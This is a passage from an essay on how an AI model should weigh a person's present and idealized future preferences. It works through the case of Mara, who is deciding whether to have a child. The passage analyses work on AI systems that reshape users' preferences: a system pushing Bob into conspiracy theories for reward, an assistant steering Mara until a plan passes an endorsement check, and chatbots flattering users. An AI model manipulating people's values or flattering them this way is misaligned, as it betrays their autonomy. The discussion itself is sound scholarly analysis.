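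Mara's first steps might be mundane, such as getting some sleep, freeing up a week, and finding out what a child would cost her. Few people would say she had been replaced by someone else, and she would be a better judge of what to read next. But Christiano thinks the method soon loses its value, once it has fixed the most obvious problems. He adds that even simple improvements can favor some of a person's conflicting desires over others.

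A person may also approve every step but not the overall change, as Mara's loss of one percent a month suggested. Suppose Mara gives independence a weight of 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reflection lowers it by 0.1 at a time. Each self accepts a successor whose weight is within 0.15 of its own.

| Step | Weight on independence | Distance from the self before | Distance from the first self |
|---|---|---|---|
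| Start | 0.9 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

All eight steps pass, but the first Mara would reject the last, who is more than five times as far from her as she would accept. If asked, she would have objected at the second step. As with Parfit's psychological connections, each Mara can be close to the next without the first being close to the last.

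Taking smaller steps does not help. Eighty steps of 0.01 would also take Mara from 0.9 to 0.1, and each would pass even if each self accepted a difference of only 0.02. The test also works in reverse, so eight approved steps could take her from 0.1 back up to 0.9. At most one of these changes can be progress, and we cannot tell which from the approvals.

The altruist might refuse to become an egoist in one evening. But if she read a chapter a week and became a little less generous each time, she might be content to go on after every chapter. Someone could get used to the bliss machine in the same way, starting with one minute a day. The test would then rule out these changes only if the novelist or engineer made them quickly.

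### Giving the first self a say

Mara could give her first self a veto over the process. It would rule out any value more than 0.15 away from her original 0.9, so her reflection would stop at 0.8, after one step. A veto would protect the altruist from both the novel and the machine, but it would protect bad values just as well. On Christmas Eve, Scrooge in *A Christmas Carol* would have vetoed the man he was the next morning, and Sharon would veto her medication.

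It is also unclear why Mara at thirty-two should hold the veto. If she gave independence a weight of only 0.5 at sixteen, she could have vetoed the woman who is now asking for advice. Callard's objection applies here, because being earlier does not by itself qualify a self to hold the veto.

A gentler remedy is to check each step with the first Mara. The reflecting self would explain her new view, and the first Mara would say whether to continue. The first Mara would also learn from these explanations. Suppose her view moves half as far in total as the reflecting self's. After three steps, the reflecting self is at 0.6 and the first Mara is at 0.75, which is just close enough. After the fourth, they are at 0.5 and 0.7, and the first Mara objects. The reflection therefore ends at 0.6, which is more change than the veto allowed but does not go all the way to 0.1.

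The result depends heavily on how much the listener hears. If she hears very little, she judges in ignorance, but if she hears everything, she has more or less gone through the reflection herself, so she is no longer an independent check on it.

Another suggestion is to have copies of a person explore a risky line of thought in a sealed room. A supervising copy would read their conclusion only if they all passed a lie-detector test when they said they had found no dangerous ideas. This would catch a copy that knew it had gone wrong. But it would miss someone whom the novel had converted, because she would sincerely believe that she had found a better way to live and that nothing she had found was dangerous.

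Finally, Mara could accept the drift. Few people of sixty would satisfy everything they wanted of themselves at sixteen, and most do not regard this as a disaster. But slow manipulation would then be very hard to tell from growth. Mara would also be accepting a drift she had not lived through. If her values really changed over thirty years, she could live independently for the early part of that time, whereas if the assistant planned according to the last self in the table, she would have to give up her independence now, while she still cared about it.

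### An advisor of ordinary size

Mara could limit how clever the reflecting self becomes instead of how far the reflection can go. Carlsmith trusts his imaginary ghost more because it is ordinary. It has not considered every argument, it cannot understand anything his own brain could not, and it seems more like him than a galaxy-sized mind does.

This is a sensible reason for trust. If the ghost reached a surprising conclusion, it could in principle explain its reasons to him, and he could argue with them. Yudkowsky's notion of the distance between a person and her extrapolated self is also partly about how hard that explanation would be. The ghost might judge the bliss machine quite well, because it could watch the users for years without receiving the reward signals, and see both how happy they were and which of their friends had stopped calling.

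The novel is a harder case. The ghost sees other people's lives vividly, which might make egoism less tempting. But an ordinary mind can understand the novel, and the ghost might read it and be converted. Limiting an advisor's intelligence keeps out values that Mara could never understand, but it doesn't keep out a seductive idea that she could understand. She could also move from 0.9 to 0.1 without becoming more intelligent.

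### What someone with firm convictions has to lose

The earlier bet on convergence was a bad one for Mara if her convictions were firm. Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on moral anti-realism, makes this argument and adds that the firmer a person's convictions, the more she risks by deferring to a kind of reflection she poorly understands.

Gloor thinks the possible gain and the possible loss are of the same kind. If all good reflection converged on one answer, its appeal would be that people felt drawn to it when they were thinking as well as they could. A firm conviction has the same appeal for someone who has already thought hard about it. On this view, a committed altruist has good reason not to read the novel, while someone who has never decided how much she owes other people might reasonably read it.

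The obvious objection is that people can be sure of their values and still be wrong. Scrooge, for example, had no doubts about money. Gloor makes an exception for people who are making easily identifiable mistakes, but it isn't clear that Scrooge was making one, unless being a miser counts. A moral realist will say that Scrooge needed his convictions shaken, however much he would have hated the prospect. A subjectivist can only say that Scrooge had a lot to lose by his own standards, and perhaps that some of his other wants, such as for company, were unmet.

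The setting of the reflection may also affect its result. Gloor points out that many people form their deepest commitments under pressure, because they see suffering that nobody else is dealing with. In an idealized reflection the world is on pause and nothing is urgent, so choosing what to care about may feel less like taking up a mission and more like finally writing a novel. A Mara with a thousand free years would have no rent to pay, no deadline for having a child, and nobody making demands on her. She might stop caring about independence simply because nothing threatened it. That would be weak evidence of how much she should value it in a life where people do make demands on her.

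Gloor suggests using more conservative kinds of reflection, which a person is fairly confident will not change her drastically. She can use them to work out the parts of her values that are still vague, while protecting the convictions she does not want to risk. Carlsmith agrees that greater confidence in one's values seems to favor this sort of caution, and thinks people who are unsure of their values might reasonably choose it too.

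Mara could therefore ask the assistant to hold fixed how much she values her independence and think through everything else. It could then help her decide where to live, how much to work, and how to look after her parents as they age. But whether to have a child depends largely on how much her independence matters compared with other things, which this kind of reflection would leave unexamined.

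## Which of a person's changing preferences should be followed?

Suppose the assistant considers three versions of Mara: the woman of thirty-two, the mother she may become, and the woman of fifty who never had a child. All three are sane and well informed, and each has some claim to speak for Mara, but they disagree. The assistant has to choose among their preferences or find a way to combine them.

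### When each choice makes the other look better

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) describes someone wondering whether to marry. If he marries, he will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that his own falls short, and prefer to be single. If he stays single, he will keep his easier standards and prefer to be married. Mara's case is more like Bykvist's example of a choice between teaching philosophy in Oxford and playing the folk fiddle in Sweden, where the person will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. In both examples, he can't use his preferences to work out which life is better for him until he knows which one he will lead.

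Bykvist argues that theories which base well-being on preferences can contradict themselves. He considers two principles that supporters of these theories would probably accept. The first is that a life is good for someone if she would like it while leading it. The second is that one life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led. Suppose a woman would feel as follows, where positive numbers mean liking and negative numbers mean dislike.

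| | Her feeling about single life | Her feeling about married life |
|---|---|---|
| If she stays single | 0 | −2 |
| If she marries | 8 | 6 |

She would prefer single life either way, so by the second principle it is better for her. But by the first principle, married life is good for her and single life isn't, so single life can't be better.

More information would remove some conflicts of this kind. A bachelor who wants to marry only if he would still want to be married afterward may change his mind when he learns that he would dislike it. But people usually don't attach that condition to their ideals. Someone who wants to be honest in old age wants this even if he will have stopped caring about honesty by then. So two versions of a person can disagree even when both have all the facts.

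Bykvist gives up the second principle. He thinks each possible self should judge only the life it leads, so only the 0 and the 6 in the table matter, and the woman should marry. If the man in the first example would dislike being married (−2) and like being single (6), he should stay single, even though he would keep wishing he had married.

Bykvist's view seems right about people who would merely envy a life they would not enjoy. It also implies that the preference of an idealized Mara, who has reflected for a thousand years, doesn't determine which life is better for the actual Mara, because the idealized Mara leads neither of the lives the actual Mara is choosing between. Her preference is at most evidence of how the actual Mara would feel.

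But Bykvist's rule also gives no weight to the present Mara's preferences, except about a life in which she stays as she is. And it favors any life that makes the person living it sufficiently pleased with it, including life in the bliss machine. Bykvist limits the rule to preferences that are rational, autonomous and authentic, and to lives that are equally worthwhile. Those limits might exclude the machine, but someone would first have to decide which changes leave a person's preferences authentic.

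### An average of selves

Richard Pettigrew tries to give some weight to the preferences of each of a person's selves. In the preface to *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he explains that he has struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, partly because he has seen friends' values change when they became parents. The book compares a person to a university, which lasts while its members come and go. The present self is like its chief executive and has to decide on behalf of all the other selves.

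The present self should rely on its own beliefs, because beliefs are meant to be true and it has already taken account of its evidence. But a future self could reasonably complain if its own values were ignored. Pettigrew therefore takes a weighted average of how the past, present and future selves value each outcome, then uses the present self's probabilities to find the option with the highest expected value.

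Suppose Mara is certain how each option would turn out, and leave her past selves aside. The scores are all on one scale.

| | Having the child | Staying childless |
|---|---|---|
| Mara now | 2 | 6 |
| Mara later, leading that life | 9 | 7 |

If her present self has weight *w*, her later self has weight 1 − *w*. The two options are then worth

2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w* for having the child, and

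6*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − *w* for staying childless.

Having the child scores higher if 9 − 7*w* is greater than 7 − *w*, which means that *w*, the present self's weight, must be less than one third. If both selves count equally, having the child scores 5.5 and staying childless scores 6.5. If the present self has a weight of 0.2, having the child scores 7.6 and staying childless scores 6.8. A weight of zero gives the same answer as Bykvist's rule.

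So the method doesn't settle Mara's question until somebody sets the weights. Pettigrew suggests that the present self should give more weight to selves with whom it is more closely connected, for example because it shares memories, beliefs or values with them, or has benefited from their sacrifices. The weights can also differ between outcomes. If the mother's values are further from Mara's than those of the later childless woman, the mother should presumably count for less. Suppose the mother has a weight of 0.5 and the later childless woman has 0.8. Having a child then scores lower than staying childless, 5.5 to 6.8, because it would change Mara so much.

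This proposal has advantages, although it can look like a prejudice against change. Pettigrew describes Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement now to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to sign, although he knows he will want the money for his children when he retires. If the older Fernando's weight were fixed, his preference would always prevail if he wanted the money badly enough. Under Pettigrew's proposal, his weight falls as his values move further from his younger self's. The same idea could protect Mara from a fanatical successor, as long as the weight falls fast enough. A self with a score of 9 and a weight of 0.5 adds 4.5 to the total, but one with a score of 100 adds 5 even at a weight of 0.05.

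The average also has a technical flaw, which Pettigrew illustrates with two friends deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. It may be a biography of the president or a political drama. Maura scores the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and is 75 percent sure that it is the biography. Noni has the opposite tastes and is 75 percent sure that it is the drama. Each therefore expects

0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1

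from going, which is better than the 0 she would get at home. But the average of their scores is −1 for either film, so averaging keeps them at home.

The same thing can happen with one person's successive selves. In another of Pettigrew's examples, adopting a girl has a value of 2 and not adopting her has a value of 1. But if the outcomes also specify whether she turns out to be an introvert or an extrovert, the value of adopting her falls to 0. Pettigrew thinks he can solve this problem. Without a solution, Mara's assistant could reverse its advice just by describing her options in more detail.

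### Strangers and mismatched scales

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul made two objections to Pettigrew's account in a 2022 review. One is that it treats a person's future selves like third parties. A committee can average its members' wishes because they are separate people, but Mara would be the mother whose wishes she is averaging. The other is that the method assumes we can compare one self's scores with another's. Research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that such comparisons are difficult.

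Pettigrew can partly answer the first objection, because his weights depend on memories and values that people don't normally share with strangers. But the weights only determine how much the mother counts. Mara may also want to understand what the mother would care about and decide whether to become someone who cares about it. She could follow the average and have the child without doing either, and Paul criticized people who choose by statistics for this same lack of authenticity.

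The second objection can change the answer. Suppose the mother uses higher numbers than Mara does, so that her 9 should be a 7. Having the child is then worth 7 − 5*w*, which is less than 7 − *w* whenever the present Mara has any weight. This two-point error changes the answer for every weight between zero and one third.

A person's willingness to gamble can show how strongly she wants things compared with one another. If Mara is indifferent between a guaranteed job and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of her best outcome and a 30 percent chance of her worst, the job lies 70 percent of the way up her scale. But that doesn't show whether her best outcome is as good for her as the mother's best outcome is for the mother. Pettigrew rejects setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, because a man would then raise his score for lemon ice cream just by imagining worse tortures.

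Instead, he proposes that people compare differences. A police officer might judge that she values her work more than she did before joining, and that the increase equals the difference she used to feel between two other outcomes. Two judgments of this kind are enough to put her earlier and later scores on one scale. That seems possible for someone who remembers her earlier self well. But Mara has to choose before she becomes a mother and can make the comparison, so her assistant would have to rely on other mothers' judgments.

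Bykvist is less worried about comparing the strength of attitudes, because people already do this when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. Mara would like both lives, so it matters how much she would like each. She wouldn't need exact numbers if she would like one and dislike the other.

The philosopher R. A. Briggs has a different proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes as inspired by prudence. It gives a person's actual preferences priority over those she would have had in other circumstances, but doesn't favor her present preferences over her future ones. This explains why Mara should care about her old age but needn't satisfy the preferences of the sailor she might have become. The proposal is harder to apply to her decision about having a child, because that decision determines whether her actual future preferences will be those of a mother or of a childless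 woman. Bykvist warns that theories relying on actual preferences can make the right choice depend on what the person is going to do. Mara would then have to predict her decision before working out what it should be.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often settle such questions by saying that they will be glad afterwards. Someone who doesn't feel like going for a run may go because he knows he will be glad he did. Could Mara have a child for the same reason?

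Pettigrew discusses an example based on work by Elizabeth Harman. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child without that risk. She would much rather wait. But if she conceives now, she will come to love that particular child so much that she will be glad she didn't wait. It would clearly be a mistake for her to conceive now because she will later be glad she did.

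Harman asks what makes the reasoning good in the runner's case and bad in Deborah's. Pettigrew thinks it is incomplete in both, because it ignores what the person wants now and makes the wrong comparison between later preferences. Suppose that Mara, as a mother, would score her own life at 9 and the childless life at 3, while as a childless woman she would score her own life at 7 and motherhood at 3. She would be glad of either choice, so her later gladness is no reason to prefer one over the other. Pettigrew instead compares the 9 with the 7, which come from different selves.

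A person can even have good reason to choose something she will wish she hadn't. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a laboratory cafeteria offers two menus. The first is a pill that makes people love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, followed by the sorbet. The second is a pill that makes them hate both, but hate the ice cream slightly less, followed by the ice cream. Anyone sensible would order the first menu and enjoy the sorbet while wishing it were ice cream.

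His method gives the right advice in Deborah's case, but for a reason that seems too weak. She would be equally happy later with either child, so the advice to wait depends on her present preference for waiting. If she didn't mind the risk now, she would have no reason under his method to wait three months.

Deborah's case also shows why a parent's gladness is weak evidence that parenthood is good for the parent. A mother can hardly wish that she had stayed childless without wishing her daughter away, so her gladness mostly shows that she loves her daughter. If Mara wants to know how good the life would be for her, she might learn more from a mother's account of an ordinary week than from an assurance that she would never regret it.

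### When the earlier self speaks against the later

Mara's instruction gives a later, wiser self authority over her present one. An advance directive instead gives authority to an earlier self, who states which medical treatments she would accept or refuse if she could no longer decide for herself. The hardest cases involve people with dementia whose earlier instructions conflict with what they now seem to want.

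The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a real woman known as Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease and seemed remarkably happy. She enjoyed sandwiches, music, and mystery novels, which she read out of order. Dworkin asks us to suppose that years earlier, while fully competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she developed once she had dementia. In this hypothetical, she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

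Dworkin thinks the doctors should follow the document. He distinguishes a person's experiential interests, which concern how her life feels, from her critical interests, which concern what she thinks makes her life good as a whole. Margo can still enjoy a sandwich, but she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole. Her earlier view is therefore the only one she has, and it still deserves respect.

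The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replies that the doctors should be guided by the woman's present interests. She is the one who will live or die, she enjoys her days, and the concerns that led her to sign may mean nothing to her now. People also sign such documents with little idea of what dementia will be like for them, and usually can't revise them once they find out. Dresser doubts, too, that most people have the kind of plan for their whole lives that Dworkin seems to assume.

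Dworkin's argument doesn't support following the present Mara's preferences over those of her idealized self. He favors the earlier Margo's preferences because she could judge her life as a whole, which the later Margo can't do. The idealized Mara could presumably do this better than the present Mara, so if that ability gives a self authority, the idealized Mara has the stronger claim.

Dresser, by contrast, sides with the later Margo because she is the one who has to live with the decision. The same reasoning favors the mother Mara would become over Mara now, since the mother will live with the decision for most of her life. But an idealized Mara whom the assistant only predicts will never live with it. If the assistant plans a life for her, the actual Mara will have to lead it. I think this is a strong reason not to let the idealized self's preferences decide, though Mara can still learn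 from them.

### When the assistant can change the preferences

So far the assistant has only weighed Mara's preferences, but an assistant that talks to her every day for twenty years will also influence them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a mathematical model.

Researchers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, and it tries to maximize the total reward. The reward is supposed to represent what a person wants, which the usual model assumes never changes. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind to the model, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change her state of mind, and each state of mind has its own way of assigning rewards.

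In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and scores the first step at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further step at +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, the total after three steps is

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100,

which is more than it would get by leaving him alone.

Mara's numbers work in a similar way. If her preferences change one year into a twenty-year plan, having the child would score 2 + 19 × 9 = 173 and staying childless would score 6 + 19 × 7 = 139. Scoring the options this way is the same as giving the present Mara a weight of one twentieth in Pettigrew's average, because her present preferences last for only one of the twenty years.

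Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define what the system should aim for and find a serious failing in each.

| Notion of alignment | Whose preferences count | Main failing |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end, applied to everything before | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
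| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | It can lock her in, or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on these, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those of each moment, provided the AI leaves their natural course unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those of the moment, looking one step ahead | It still permits clickbait, and the AI is less capable |
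| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set she could come to have must find the AI's plan at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction passes |

An example adapted from Parfit shows that initial reward isn't the safest choice for someone who fears manipulation, even though it looks like it. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. An AI that serves this ambition would push him into poetry, and doing so would change his preferences. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved.

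Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward. Mara's instruction belongs in the same category, since it tells the assistant to serve the preferences of one idealized Mara. Unambiguous desirability is the most cautious of the eight. It would allow the assistant to find Mara a better dentist but rule out a plan for having a child if her present preferences counted against that plan.

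Carroll and colleagues also apply these notions to existing systems. They liken recommender systems that learn to maximize clicks over time to real-time reward. They liken reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's judgments of their answers, to final reward. People give those judgments after reading the answer, so a chatbot can get favorable ones by flattering them or hiding information.

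The examples are deliberately simple, and they treat the way people's preferences would change as already known. Carroll and colleagues reasonably reply that this strengthens their conclusion, because choosing among the eight remains difficult even with perfect knowledge. They also note that the same numbers can describe influence that most people would welcome. If Bob were a frightened patient and the unwanted first step were therapy, few people would object to the system's choice. An assistant therefore can't determine from the mathematics alone whether it is helping someone to develop or replacing her values.

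### A contented successor

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from a similar model but accept that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want. They propose limits on that influence. One of these, reflective endorsement, judges a whole course of events by the preferences the person has at the end of it. The course is acceptable only if

*D* ≤ *ε*,

where *D* is how dissatisfied she would then be with what happened, and *ε* is the most dissatisfaction that the designers will tolerate.

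A person's answer can depend on when the designers choose to ask. Mara might regret having a child after six months of broken sleep but be glad of it after twenty years. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and mention that designers could instead require endorsement over a longer period.

The larger problem is that the assistant can help shape the person who judges the plan, and choosing a better date wouldn't prevent this. If *ε* is 2 and Mara as a mother would rate her dissatisfaction at 5, the plan fails. But suppose the assistant also spends years steering her toward contented mothers and away from her unmarried friends, until her dissatisfaction falls to 1. The plan now passes, though her life is no better by the standards she had at thirty-two.

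Pettigrew (2022) discusses a similar worry about government policy in *Nudging for changing selves*. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge, a gentle push toward one option, is legitimate if it makes people better off by their own judgment. Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

Used alone, reflective endorsement gives a system a reason to produce a contented successor to Mara. The criterion limits how the system may pursue its estimate of her well-being. It doesn't reward contentment itself, so the system gets no credit for reducing her dissatisfaction from 1 to 0. But if the plan with the highest estimate would leave her dissatisfaction at 5, the system can make that plan acceptable by changing her. It would have an even stronger reason to do so if its estimate depended largely on how satisfied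 she said she was.

Kanwal and Tran also require that a person's wants, goals and values not conflict too much, and that the AI not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When the AI is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. These limits would rule out lying to Mara about single life, but they might still allow a careful selection of true stories and pleasant company.

Their limit on total influence is more relevant. It compares a person's expected preferences under the AI's plan with those she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. Suppose Mara would otherwise keep giving independence a weight of 0.9, and the permitted difference is 0.15. The assistant could not lower that weight below 0.75, however gradually it acted. This avoids the problem with small steps, where each self compared itself only with the one before.

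But if motherhood itself would lower the weight to 0.3, the same limit would stop the assistant from recommending that she have a child, even if she would flourish as a mother. A different baseline might allow the recommendation, so whoever chooses the baseline decides much of the question. The formula also compares averages. If someone's weight would otherwise be 0.5, a plan with an even chance of moving it to 0.1 or 0.9 would count as no influence, because the average is still 0.5.

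Voorhoeve thinks any measure of welfare based on satisfying preferences has serious drawbacks when preferences can change. If we judge the change by a person's present preferences, we ignore how she would see her interests afterwards, but if we use her later ones, we may be relying on values that are alien to her now. He suggests measuring welfare instead by a list of goods that people with many different ideas of a good life would recognize.

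Such a list might include health, friendship and some control over one's own time. It would help identify what a successor lacks if she is content but has lost her friends and no longer misses them. But independence and closeness to a child could both be on the list, and the different Maras would still disagree about how much of one to give up for the other.

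## What should an AI do when a person and her predicted idealized self disagree?

Mara's possible selves may never agree about how much independence to give up, but an assistant that acts for her sometimes has to choose. Suppose her employer offers her a five-year posting with constant travel and wants an answer in six weeks. Mara tells the assistant to accept. The assistant predicts that if she had thought it through, she would decline, stay where she is and have a child. Mara also asked for a plan that her wiser self would endorse, so both of the conflicting instructions came from her present self.

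### More the people we wished we were

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) introduces his proposal with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, and handing him box A would not help him.

If Fred learned where the diamond is, nobody would call him a different person. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and we want to know how he would program a powerful one. He would need years of education, and he would have to answer moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. Different possible Freds would write different programs, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of them.

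Yudkowsky wants an AI to act on what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and "were more the people we wished we were", as far as the resulting wishes agree. The fourth condition matters most for identity because it gives the present person some say over how the extrapolation changes her. In one example, Fred decides to murder Steve. He claims that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If an AI extrapolated this hope, the resulting Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

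Mara might similarly wish that she were more patient, or less afraid of depending on people. An extrapolation that changed her in these ways would follow her own wishes, even if she ended up wanting a child. But if she is proud of her independence as it is, this condition gives the AI no reason to weaken it. Knowing more or thinking for longer might still weaken it, although she never wished for that.

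Yudkowsky insists that the extrapolation climb "from the foothills of your current self". A slightly wiser Mara could then improve the standard of wisdom for the next stage, while the AI tracked how far she had moved from where she began. Under simple stepwise approval, the AI would not track that distance. But Mara may be as torn about who she wishes she were as she is about how to reflect.

### Distance, muddle and spread

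Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of an extrapolation and calls them ad hoc. One of them, *spread*, is how unpredictable or random the extrapolated wish is. If Mara's attachment to independence would end up at 70 or 30 depending on which book she read first, her extrapolated wish has a lot of spread.

*Muddle* means self-contradiction. Yudkowsky's example is a person who would not want a banana if he got one, but would complain if he didn't get one. Bykvist describes a man with a similarly muddled preference, who would prefer to be single if he married and would prefer to be married if he stayed single.

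*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation, as Fred would about the box. At a medium distance, she would need a long education and a good deal of argument before the wish seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would find the wish incomprehensible, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from finding it outrageous or annoying.

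Distance combines understanding with agreement, so this scale has no clear place for the disagreement Mara fears most. She can understand that a woman might love her daughter and stop minding the loss of her freedom, but perhaps no argument would persuade her to share that woman's wishes unless her values changed first.

### When the wish cannot be explained

Yudkowsky would have an AI be much more willing to prevent actions than to impose changes based on a predicted wish it could not explain to the person. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp. He thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

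What counts as forbidding is less clear in Mara's case. "Don't take the posting" sounds like a warning, but if her only alternative is to stay home and have a child, it has the same effect as a command to do that. Yudkowsky also says that an AI needs less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer people into one. By that rule, the assistant could give great weight to a warning against sterilization next month, because heeding it would leave Mara free to live almost any way she liked, and little weight to a recommendation of one particular life.

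When spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, he wants it to keep options open. This is sensible for the distant future, but Mara has six weeks to decide. If the assistant leaves the question pending, the offer will lapse, and if she waits long enough, she may no longer be able to have a child.

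While writing the document, Yudkowsky came to regard these rules about influence as optional, because they might make it too hard to replace a flawed design with a better one. He can even imagine turning the world over to an incomprehensible volition, though he would want "a comprehensible reason" for doing so.

Yudkowsky is stricter about friends. He thinks a helpful human should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at such predictions and too inclined to interfere. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a very powerful AI, which he imagines working from a detailed model of each person's mind. Mara's assistant is more like the friend, since it knows her mainly from what she has told it.

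His proposal also concerns humanity as a whole. If people went on living under it, he would want it to set a few background rules for everyone rather than optimize the details of individual lives. Even if it worked perfectly, it would probably leave Mara to answer her employer herself.

### Better information and different values

In his comment on the article by Muehlhauser and crazy88, Yudkowsky outlines how an AI could handle simpler cases. The AI models how a person makes decisions, separating what she ultimately values from what she believes. Then it replaces her beliefs with its own more accurate ones and runs the model again. In the second run, the person who was about to drink bleach chooses water. For Mara, this might reveal that she wants the posting only because she believes she could easily have a child at forty-five. But the procedure holds her values fixed, so it can't be used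 to decide what the assistant should do if thinking would change them.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider informed preferences only a partial solution, for much the same reason. An AI can correct for a person's false beliefs and may be able to infer what she would want if she thought harder. But preferences also change through drift, deliberate choice and transformation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that these changes don't make preferences more informed or rational, so an AI can't choose between the old and new ones by asking which are better informed.

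That claim is slightly too strong for parenthood, since a mother has learned what it is like to have a child. But it does not follow that her new priorities are better informed than her old ones.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose assistant should follow standards for its role instead of trying to match one set of preferences. A good assistant admits it is uncertain what a person wants. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her make as informed a decision as possible, without pretending to know which option is better or trying to optimize her life. It lets her values change in acceptable ways without manipulating or restricting them. Developers could train an assistant on people's judgments of what good assistance looks like, as they already train systems to be helpful and harmless.

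On this view, Mara's assistant should explain what the posting involves and what a child might do to her career, and leave the choice to her. The assistant then doesn't have to decide which Mara is the true one. But someone still has to decide which ways of changing her are "acceptable", which again raises the problem of telling development from replacement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should settle such standards collectively. People might well agree that an assistant should not lie to Mara or wear her down, but would find it harder to agree on how many contented mothers it may introduce her to.

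### Dropping anchor or chasing the horizon

Even an assistant that leaves decisions to Mara needs some idea of what she cares about, and it has to decide when to revise that idea. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the Anchoring Problem. If the assistant keeps to the values she started with (dropping anchor), it may fail to notice that she has really changed, but if it accepts whatever she says now (chasing the horizon), it may indulge every excuse and passing mood.

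Lang imagines a personalized AI advisor that keeps two models of its user, one of her as she is and one of the person she aspires to be. Its advice aims to narrow the gap between them. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat a meat dish that her host has offered. The advisor recommends declining because she wants to be a vegetarian, and she replies that she does not recognize herself in this description. The advisor may have misunderstood her from the start, her values may have changed, or she may still want to be a vegetarian and be making excuses because the meat smells good.

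To find out, Lang wants the advisor and the user to reason together. If she says she never cared about vegetarianism, the advisor should check whether its model was wrong. If she says she no longer cares, it should ask what changed. Each should give the other reasons, and the advisor should ask for more explanation when a change is sudden, large and poorly motivated than when it is small. She doesn't have to prove that her new values are correct, only that they are hers. If the evidence remains unclear, the advisor keeps its models unchanged for now.

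The aspirational self in this account is someone the user already wants to become, so it differs from the woman who has reflected for a thousand years. If Mara aspires to be a generous friend who answers to nobody, the advisor has no reason to steer her toward motherhood. It would ask why she wants the posting and whether she is running from something. But if she became a mother and said her priorities had changed, it could accept this, since Lang holds that a transformative experience justifies a radical change of course.

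The extra scrutiny of sudden changes would miss a slow drift, such as Mara losing one percent of her attachment each month. It could also make the advisor suspicious of someone who realizes after one honest conversation that she has wanted a child for years. Still, reasoning with Mara has a clear advantage over predicting her, because she can correct the advisor.

Lang also discusses the philosopher Matthieu Queloz's objection that a personalized system "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Two options may be so evenly matched that neither is better for a person until she commits to one. If Mara's choice is like that, there may be no answer yet for the assistant to predict. Lang thinks reasoning with the user avoids the objection because it leaves the decision to her. He also argues that a personalized advisor should not become a dictator that disregards the user's perspective, even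 if she asks it to. So he would presumably deny that Mara's original instruction authorizes the assistant to ignore her.

### Goals people choose and limits they cannot waive

Two proposals from 2026 rely less on predicting what a person would come to want. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Flourishing includes health, meaning, character and close relationships, but they think people should choose which goals an AI pursues for them, rather than have it impose one ideal of the good life. They contrast "consented guidance", in which a user authorizes a system to help her act on her higher-order goals, with a system that defines those goals for her.

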